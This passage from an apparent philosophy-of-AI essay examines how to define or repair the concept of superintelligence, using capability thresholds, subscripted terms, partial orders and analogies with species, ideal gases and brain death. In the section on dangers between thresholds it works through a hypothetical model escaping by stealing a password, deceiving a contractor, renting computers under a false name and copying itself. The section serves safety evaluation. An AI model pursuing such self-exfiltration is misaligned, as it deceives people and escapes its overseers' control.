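| Bostrom's superpowers | Medium, since the abilities have no levels | High | High for takeover scenarios | High | That a system with one can't fail |
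| Carlsmith's three conditions | Medium, since awareness is hard to test | High | High for arguments about losing control | Medium | Few |
| Transformative AI | Low until the effects appear | Medium | High for long-range planning | High | That the change will be good, or slow enough to notice |
| Comprehensive AI services | Low | Medium | Medium, mainly for design | Low | That services always stay under control |
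| Superhuman coder | High | Low | High for forecasting AI research | Medium | That it is as good at other work |
| METR's time horizon | High for its own tasks | Low | High for tracking software skills | Medium | That it measures hours of independent work |
| Super-equipped intelligence | Low | Medium | Low so far | High | That nothing surprising can happen |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Low until someone chooses the tasks | High | Unproven | Medium | That it is already superhuman at everything |

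The two most precise concepts keep the least of the original idea of superintelligence, probably because METR and the AI Futures Project made them measurable by concentrating on programming, a small part of what Good and Bostrom were writing about. Carlsmith kept more of the original idea, but his concept includes a condition that nobody yet knows how to test. A laboratory could reasonably use the first kind of concept for its weekly measurements and the second for deciding what to measure.

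### Dangers between the thresholds

The main objection to replacing the concept of superintelligence with separate abilities is that a dangerous system might not be outstanding at any of them. Suppose a company sets thresholds for hacking, persuasion, earning money and avoiding detection, each at an 80% success rate on difficult tasks. A new model scores 60% on all four, so the company treats it as safe to run with ordinary safeguards.

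The model then tries to escape in five steps. It has to obtain an administrator's password, persuade a contractor to approve a data transfer, earn money by programming, rent computers under a false name and copy itself onto them. A competent criminal could do all of this, and the model is below every threshold. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding at each step and only one attempt, its chance of completing the plan is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if it can try each step up to three times, its chance at each rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 72%.

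*Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly argues that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Software that is strong in only one or two of these can still need a person to provide the others. A malicious person may be willing to provide them, and as Sotos points out, the two together would be at least as good as a human at everything and far better wherever the software is superhuman. Testing the software alone would miss these combined capabilities, though trials in which volunteers use it would reveal some of them.

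Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold can cover several abilities together. The company could build a replica of its own network, with imitation contractors and rented computers, and measure how often the model escapes. A 72% success rate would be hard to overlook. Testers have been doing something like this since at least 2023, when the group that became METR published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The group tested four agents on 12 tasks relevant to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles, and the agents completed only the easiest. Carlsmith's three conditions are also a combined threshold, since a system has to meet all of them.

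Testing a whole plan can also show which safeguards would help most. In the example, suppose half of the model's failed attempts alert staff, who then shut it down. The model's chance of success falls from 72% to about 23%, although it is no worse at hacking or persuasion. A company that looked only at separate scores for each skill would have had no reason to prefer better alarms to better passwords.

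However, no company could test every combination. Ten abilities can form 45 pairs, and more than a thousand groups of two or more. Long, realistic tests are also expensive. Just timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Testers therefore have to use threat models to choose the combinations that matter, and they will miss any plan nobody thought of. A cheaper method is to flag any model with several fairly high scores, say above 50%, but this would also flag many harmless models that are decent at everything.

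Companies can revise their thresholds when they learn about a new danger, which works well if dangers appear slowly. But if time horizons keep growing tenfold every year, a list updated once a year could be badly out of date by the next update. Revisions can also remove items from a list, as when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. And a company can't add a new ability until somebody notices it, which might happen in a test or in an accident.

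The word "superintelligence" wouldn't help testers find an ability missing from their list, since it doesn't tell them where to look. A measure of overall capability, such as Epoch's index, could help if a model scoring well above its predecessors triggered weeks of open-ended investigation. But overall capability is a general concept, so anyone who wants to speak only of specific abilities would have to give up this safeguard or explain what else could trigger the investigation.

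## Ways to repair the concept

A company that wants overall capability to trigger an investigation needs a general concept, and it could try to repair the concept of superintelligence instead of inventing a new one. In *Conceptual engineering*, the philosopher Thomasson (2021) lists several reasons to work on a concept and gives each its own test of success. If a concept produces paradoxes, the repair should remove them. If it no longer serves its purpose, the repair should make it serve that purpose again. For instance, people use the concept of death to decide when doctors may stop treatment and when heirs can inherit. Once machines could keep patients breathing, those decisions required a more precise concept.

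### Filling in the blanks

In an example from *Verbal Disputes*, one person says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another says that he isn't, meaning not tall for a basketball player. They don't really disagree. "Superintelligent" leaves even more unstated than "tall" does. A speaker could supply what is missing by filling in the form "superintelligent relative to comparator C, on domains D, by margin M, with resources R."

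Claims about AGI have similar gaps. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort each side may use. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but three other families didn't. The claim couldn't be judged under definitions based on economic effects without data on how far AI had replaced workers.

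The form can make a vague forecast testable. Croxton reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which means 2027. A reader can't tell from this what would have to happen in 2027 to prove the experts wrong. Here is one way to complete it:

| Setting | What the forecaster could specify |
|---|---|
| Comparator | Teams of five professionals, each with ten years' experience in the field |
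| Domains | 60 tasks, five from each of 12 professions, which an outside panel writes and keeps secret |
| Margin | Judges who don't know who did the work prefer the AI system's version in at least 54 tasks |
| Resources | A week per task for each side, no human help for the AI system, and at most $15,000 of computing per task, roughly the team's pay |

Anyone with enough money could then run the contest. If the best system at the end of 2027 won 41 tasks, the forecast would be wrong on this definition, even if winning 41 was impressive. Testers could also try today's systems on a similar set of tasks to see how far short they fall. The experts would still have to replace "may" with a probability, because otherwise no result could count against their forecast.

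The resources a system may use in a test are easy to overlook, but they affect what the test measures. Without a spending limit, a developer could have its system write a thousand versions of each report and pick the best. That might fairly test what a government could do with the system, but not what a small hospital could do. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares AI systems with experts under identical constraints, including price limits.

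Completing the form makes the comparison explicit, though somebody still has to choose the settings. The experts might say that winning 54 tasks has little to do with what worried them, but they could at least point to the setting they would change.

Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, describe a precedent from the philosopher Björn Lundgren. He defined information security as appropriate access to information, where the needs of the people involved determine what is appropriate. A hospital's needs differ from a newspaper's, and both will change over the next ten years, but the definition can stay the same. Researchers could similarly update the comparator or the tasks without inventing a new concept of superintelligence each time.

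The form also allows very narrow domains. Someone could truthfully call Stockfish superintelligent relative to all unaided humans on chess. This has some precedent, since *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom envisaged "domain-specific" superintelligences as well as general ones. But a company could then use the word "superintelligence" to advertise software that only schedules deliveries. People who use the form could reserve the unqualified word for systems with some minimum breadth, if they could agree on the minimum.

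### Different names for different jobs

The form is less useful when one person means ability and another means power. For arguments about what something is, Chalmers recommends the "subscript gambit," a version of the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and give each definition its own label. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another defines it as being the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask which one moral responsibility requires.

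Researchers could split "superintelligence" into separate terms for its different uses. "Expert superintelligence" could mean outperforming experts on an agreed list of tasks, "takeover superintelligence" could mean being able to overpower humanity, and "statutory superintelligence" could mean whatever a particular law restricts. A brilliant system on an isolated computer might have expert superintelligence but no way to take over. A million mediocre hacking agents with a common goal might be able to take over without outperforming experts at much else. If a law restricted systems based on their computing power, an enormous weather model could be a statutory superintelligence without being a threat to anyone.

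Biologists have worked with a divided concept of species for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, they have more than twenty definitions. Some group organisms by interbreeding, others by ecological niche and others by ancestry. Odenbaugh's *Threading the Needle* discusses an example from the philosopher of biology Marc Ereshefsky. Three groups of organisms, A, B and C, each have a distinct ancestry. B and C share a niche, A and B interbreed, and C reproduces asexually. Classifying by ancestry gives three species. Classifying by niche gives two, because B and C belong together. Classifying by interbreeding gives one, made up of A and B, and leaves C outside any species.

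Ereshefsky suggested replacing "species" with "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies". By 2000, he had accepted that the word was too well established in schools, laws and biology to discard soon, and he settled for advising care in technical discussions.

In *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, Brigandt (2003) agrees that biologists may need several species concepts but thinks they should also keep the general one, because it sets a standard for the others. A good species concept should pick out species and help explain how they evolve and behave. Brigandt would eliminate a general concept if it couldn't support the generalisations people expected from it, or if its successors had little to do with its original role.

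Expert and takeover superintelligence both continue the idea Good and Bostrom wrote about, so they could share a general concept. A legal category based on computing power has much less to do with that idea and might be better with an unrelated name. It is less clear whether the general concept supports the generalisations people want. For example, "a superintelligence could escape human control" may be reliably true only of takeover superintelligence, where it would be true by definition.

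AI researchers also have no agreed example of a superintelligence to study, whereas biologists could study many species that people recognised long before anyone had a good theory of what a species was.

Someone might still ask which of the new concepts is really superintelligence. *Verbal Disputes* argues that once people agree on everything else, this question is only about how people use the word or should use it. The answer can still matter if something depends on the word, such as a prize that pays out only if one definition is correct. Sanders and Casar's bill attaches a prison sentence to the word, so the question would still matter to a defendant after the concept was split, unless the law also specified which of the new concepts the word referred to.

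### A scale without a threshold

Researchers could also repair the concept by asking only how far a system exceeds people, not whether it has become superintelligent. This would remove arguments about where superintelligence begins. It would go further than Genewein and colleagues, who already treat intelligence as a continuum.

If superintelligence is a matter of degree, lawmakers can still draw the lines they need by setting different limits on the same scale for different purposes, as they do with alcohol. A driver may have up to 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in England and 50 in Scotland, while a British pilot may have 20. None of these limits defines drunkenness, and the police can enforce them without a definition.

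However, blood alcohol is a single quantity, while AI systems have many uneven abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure the speed of learning instead of separate skills, but that speed also varies from task to task.

A ranking can use more than one dimension if it can leave some pairs unranked. Russia is bigger than Japan in both area and population. Canada is bigger than India in area but much smaller in population, so neither is simply bigger. Mathematicians call a ranking like this a partial order.

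*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) counts an AI system as superintelligent if it dominates every combination of average abilities that an all-human firm could have. The comparison takes each ability, including coordination, separately, so nobody has to decide how much skill at law makes up for a weakness in chemistry. The paper uses a separate term, "supercooperative", for AI whose output per member would keep growing without limit as an all-AI firm grew. A system could be "supercompetent", meaning better than every human in every productive domain, without being supercooperative, if large numbers of copies got in one another's way.

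A partial order can rank more pairs of systems when abilities rise together. If two systems' scores on different abilities were independent, one system would beat the other on both of two abilities half the time, but on all of ten abilities only once in 512 comparisons. AI models' scores tend to rise together, so the order can rank many new models against old ones, but it will rarely rank a model against people. For example, a system that is better than everyone at mathematics but worse than everyone at reading diagrams is neither above the human range nor within it.

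This describes uneven systems accurately, but a regulator still has to decide what to do about them. A coverage score could help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* calculates it as the share of task families in which a system clearly beats the experts, so a system that wins nine of 12 families scores 0.75. Coverage can rank any two systems, but only by counting every family equally, and dividing the families differently would change the score.

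### Keeping the word for a limit

Physicists often reason about an ideal gas, whose particles take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the ideal gas law predicts the pressure in a bicycle tyre to within about 1%. Physicists also know where the law fails. At room temperature, for example, carbon dioxide turns into a liquid at around 60 atmospheres, which an ideal gas would never do. They can improve the prediction by allowing for the particles' size and attraction.

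Researchers could keep "superintelligence" for a theoretical limit such as AIXI, and use capability terms for systems people might build. This would stop people from crediting real systems with the powers of a perfect one. Genewein and colleagues, who call this limit Universal AI, also use the theory to show what no system could do. For example, it bounds how much any agent could learn from a given amount of data.

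The comparison with gases fails when someone wants to know how close a real system is to the limit. Engineers can calculate this for engines. If a power station takes in heat at 500°C and releases it at 20°C, no engine could turn more than about 62% of the heat into work, so an engine that converts 45% could gain at most about 17 percentage points. Nobody can give such a figure for an AI system's distance from AIXI, partly because it would depend on the choice of reference machine.

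This repair also does worst on continuity. If superintelligence is a limit that nobody can reach, a law against building it prohibits nothing. A company could keep a promise never to build superintelligence while building a system that could overpower humanity. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the limit its own name and using "artificial superintelligence" for systems that people might build. That seems better, but the older term still needs its own repair.

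### Why a repair might not last

A good design could fail because too many people use the word for too many things. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, van de Poel (2025) of Delft University of Technology contrasts generic concepts with specific ones. People use the generic concept of control in many settings for many purposes, while engineers use the specific concept of closed-loop control for systems that correct themselves by feedback, such as thermostats. Van de Poel thinks experts can design specific concepts but not generic ones. A generic concept has no single function by which to judge a new version, and changing it disrupts related concepts. Experts also can't control how everyone else uses it, and it is unclear who has the authority to change it.

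Superintelligence is fairly generic by this standard, although van de Poel treats the distinction as a matter of degree and the word is much less entrenched than "freedom" or "nature". His example of brain death suggests a way round the problem. After the invention of the mechanical ventilator in the 1950s, doctors could keep a patient's heart beating without any brain activity, and people weren't sure whether such patients were alive. A committee at Harvard proposed the concept of brain death to help doctors decide how to treat these patients and when they could take organs for transplant. The committee didn't try to redefine life or death in general, and doctors soon adopted the concept.

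AI testers could do the same by defining "expert superintelligence" for their own reports, while campaigners go on using "superintelligence" as they like. The objection is much stronger against reserving "superintelligence" for a theoretical limit, because that would work only if nearly everyone changed how they used the word.

Heavily qualified terms are also hard to campaign with. The word "superintelligence" is useful to campaigners largely because it is short, and they would struggle to rally people around a definition that specifies 54 tasks out of 60 and a spending limit. Agreed default conditions could let people use the short term without losing precision. For example, people can say that water boils at 100°C without adding "at sea-level pressure" because that condition is widely understood, and anyone in Denver, where water boils at about 95°C, can look up why the figure differs.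 Superintelligence has no such defaults, and the companies, campaigners and governments that would have to agree on them have reasons to want different ones.

People arguing about superintelligence might never agree on what it means. In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts, such as democracy, which competent people dispute endlessly. This is partly because calling a country a democracy praises it as well as describing it. Aguilera Briones argues that intelligence has several of the features Gallie listed. The word is a compliment, it covers many things at once, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival groups know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Superintelligence fits Gallie's account less well, because the people arguing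 about it have no existing example to share.

Even a partial fit suggests that better test results won't produce agreement on what superintelligence is. This is a stronger argument against a single correct definition than against repair. People who disagree about the nature of democracy can still agree to check whether observers from every party could watch the vote count. For any definition meant to serve the public, Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote it, who stands to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. But Aguilera Briones also notes that research on how AI systems behave can go ahead without the label "AGI", and critics of "superintelligence" could say the same about that word.

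People outside a field also tend to drop the subscripts and prefixes from its terms. Doctors distinguish type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, from type 2, in which it responds poorly to insulin. A headline saying that weight loss can reverse diabetes is at best true of type 2, and it may lead people to give bad advice to a relative with type 1. Doctors keep the labels because the treatments differ. Researchers might keep "takeover superintelligence" in technical papers for a similar reason, but journalists might still shorten it to "superintelligence".

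Chalmers thinks a new word or prefix is somewhat easier to introduce than a new meaning for an old word. His examples include "access consciousness", the philosopher Ned Block's term for one strand of what people mean by consciousness. But Chalmers thinks the hardest part of conceptual engineering is changing how other people use words, and says his own attempts fail much more often than they succeed. It may be safer to choose a label that does little harm when someone shortens it. If a journalist cuts "takeover-capable AI" to "AI", readers lose information but don't get a false impression of how capable the system is.

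### What abandonment would cost

Biologists who want to give up "species" face a legal problem. The US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to conserve endangered species, and its list has more than 1,600 entries. If scientists announced that there was no such category, politicians who wanted weaker protection could use the announcement against the law. The biologist Brent Mishler would accept the need for new laws and decide case by case which lineages to protect. Odenbaugh replies that there are far too many lineages for that, and that nobody should give up the existing laws without a reasonable replacement. He repairs the concept by defining a species as the least inclusive lineage that a legitimate classification system recognises, so biologists can keep using different systems.

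For now, abandoning the concept of superintelligence would cause fewer legal problems, because the two bills in Congress that define it haven't become law. It would cause more if Congress set up an agency to enforce a ban. Even now, opponents of regulation could present researchers dropping the word as an admission that the danger was imaginary, and the researchers would have to spend time explaining why that doesn't follow.

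Discarding the concept would also weaken the connection with sixty years of writing about machines far more intelligent than people. Brigandt raises a similar difficulty about species. Darwin used that concept to explain how new species arise, so anyone who calls it useless has to explain what Darwin achieved with it. A student who knew only about time horizons and capability thresholds might not find Bostrom's arguments by searching for those terms, and would have to translate the arguments before using them. This problem is fairly small, though. Good wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines, and later writers easily saw that he was discussing the same subject.

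A name for what several risks have in common would be harder to replace. Van de Poel values generic concepts partly because they connect different practices and can apply to new situations before anyone has designed a specific concept for them. Suppose a system writes software that no engineer can fully check, designs drugs that no chemist can assess, and negotiates contracts with consequences that no lawyer can foresee. These different risks arise because the system is more capable than the people supervising it. A company with a separate team for each risk might not notice that all its safeguards depended on human reviewers. Someone who had dropped the word "superintelligence" could say "AI beyond human supervision", which names the problem more directly. But that phrase isn't an exact substitute, because it would also cover a mediocre system that worked too fast for anyone to follow.

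Any replacement for "superintelligence" would start with less public recognition and could take years of repetition to work as a warning. Meta and the White House would also keep using the old word in their own ways, and fewer researchers would contradict them. But the familiar word does little good as a warning if it leads people to watch only for a godlike machine.
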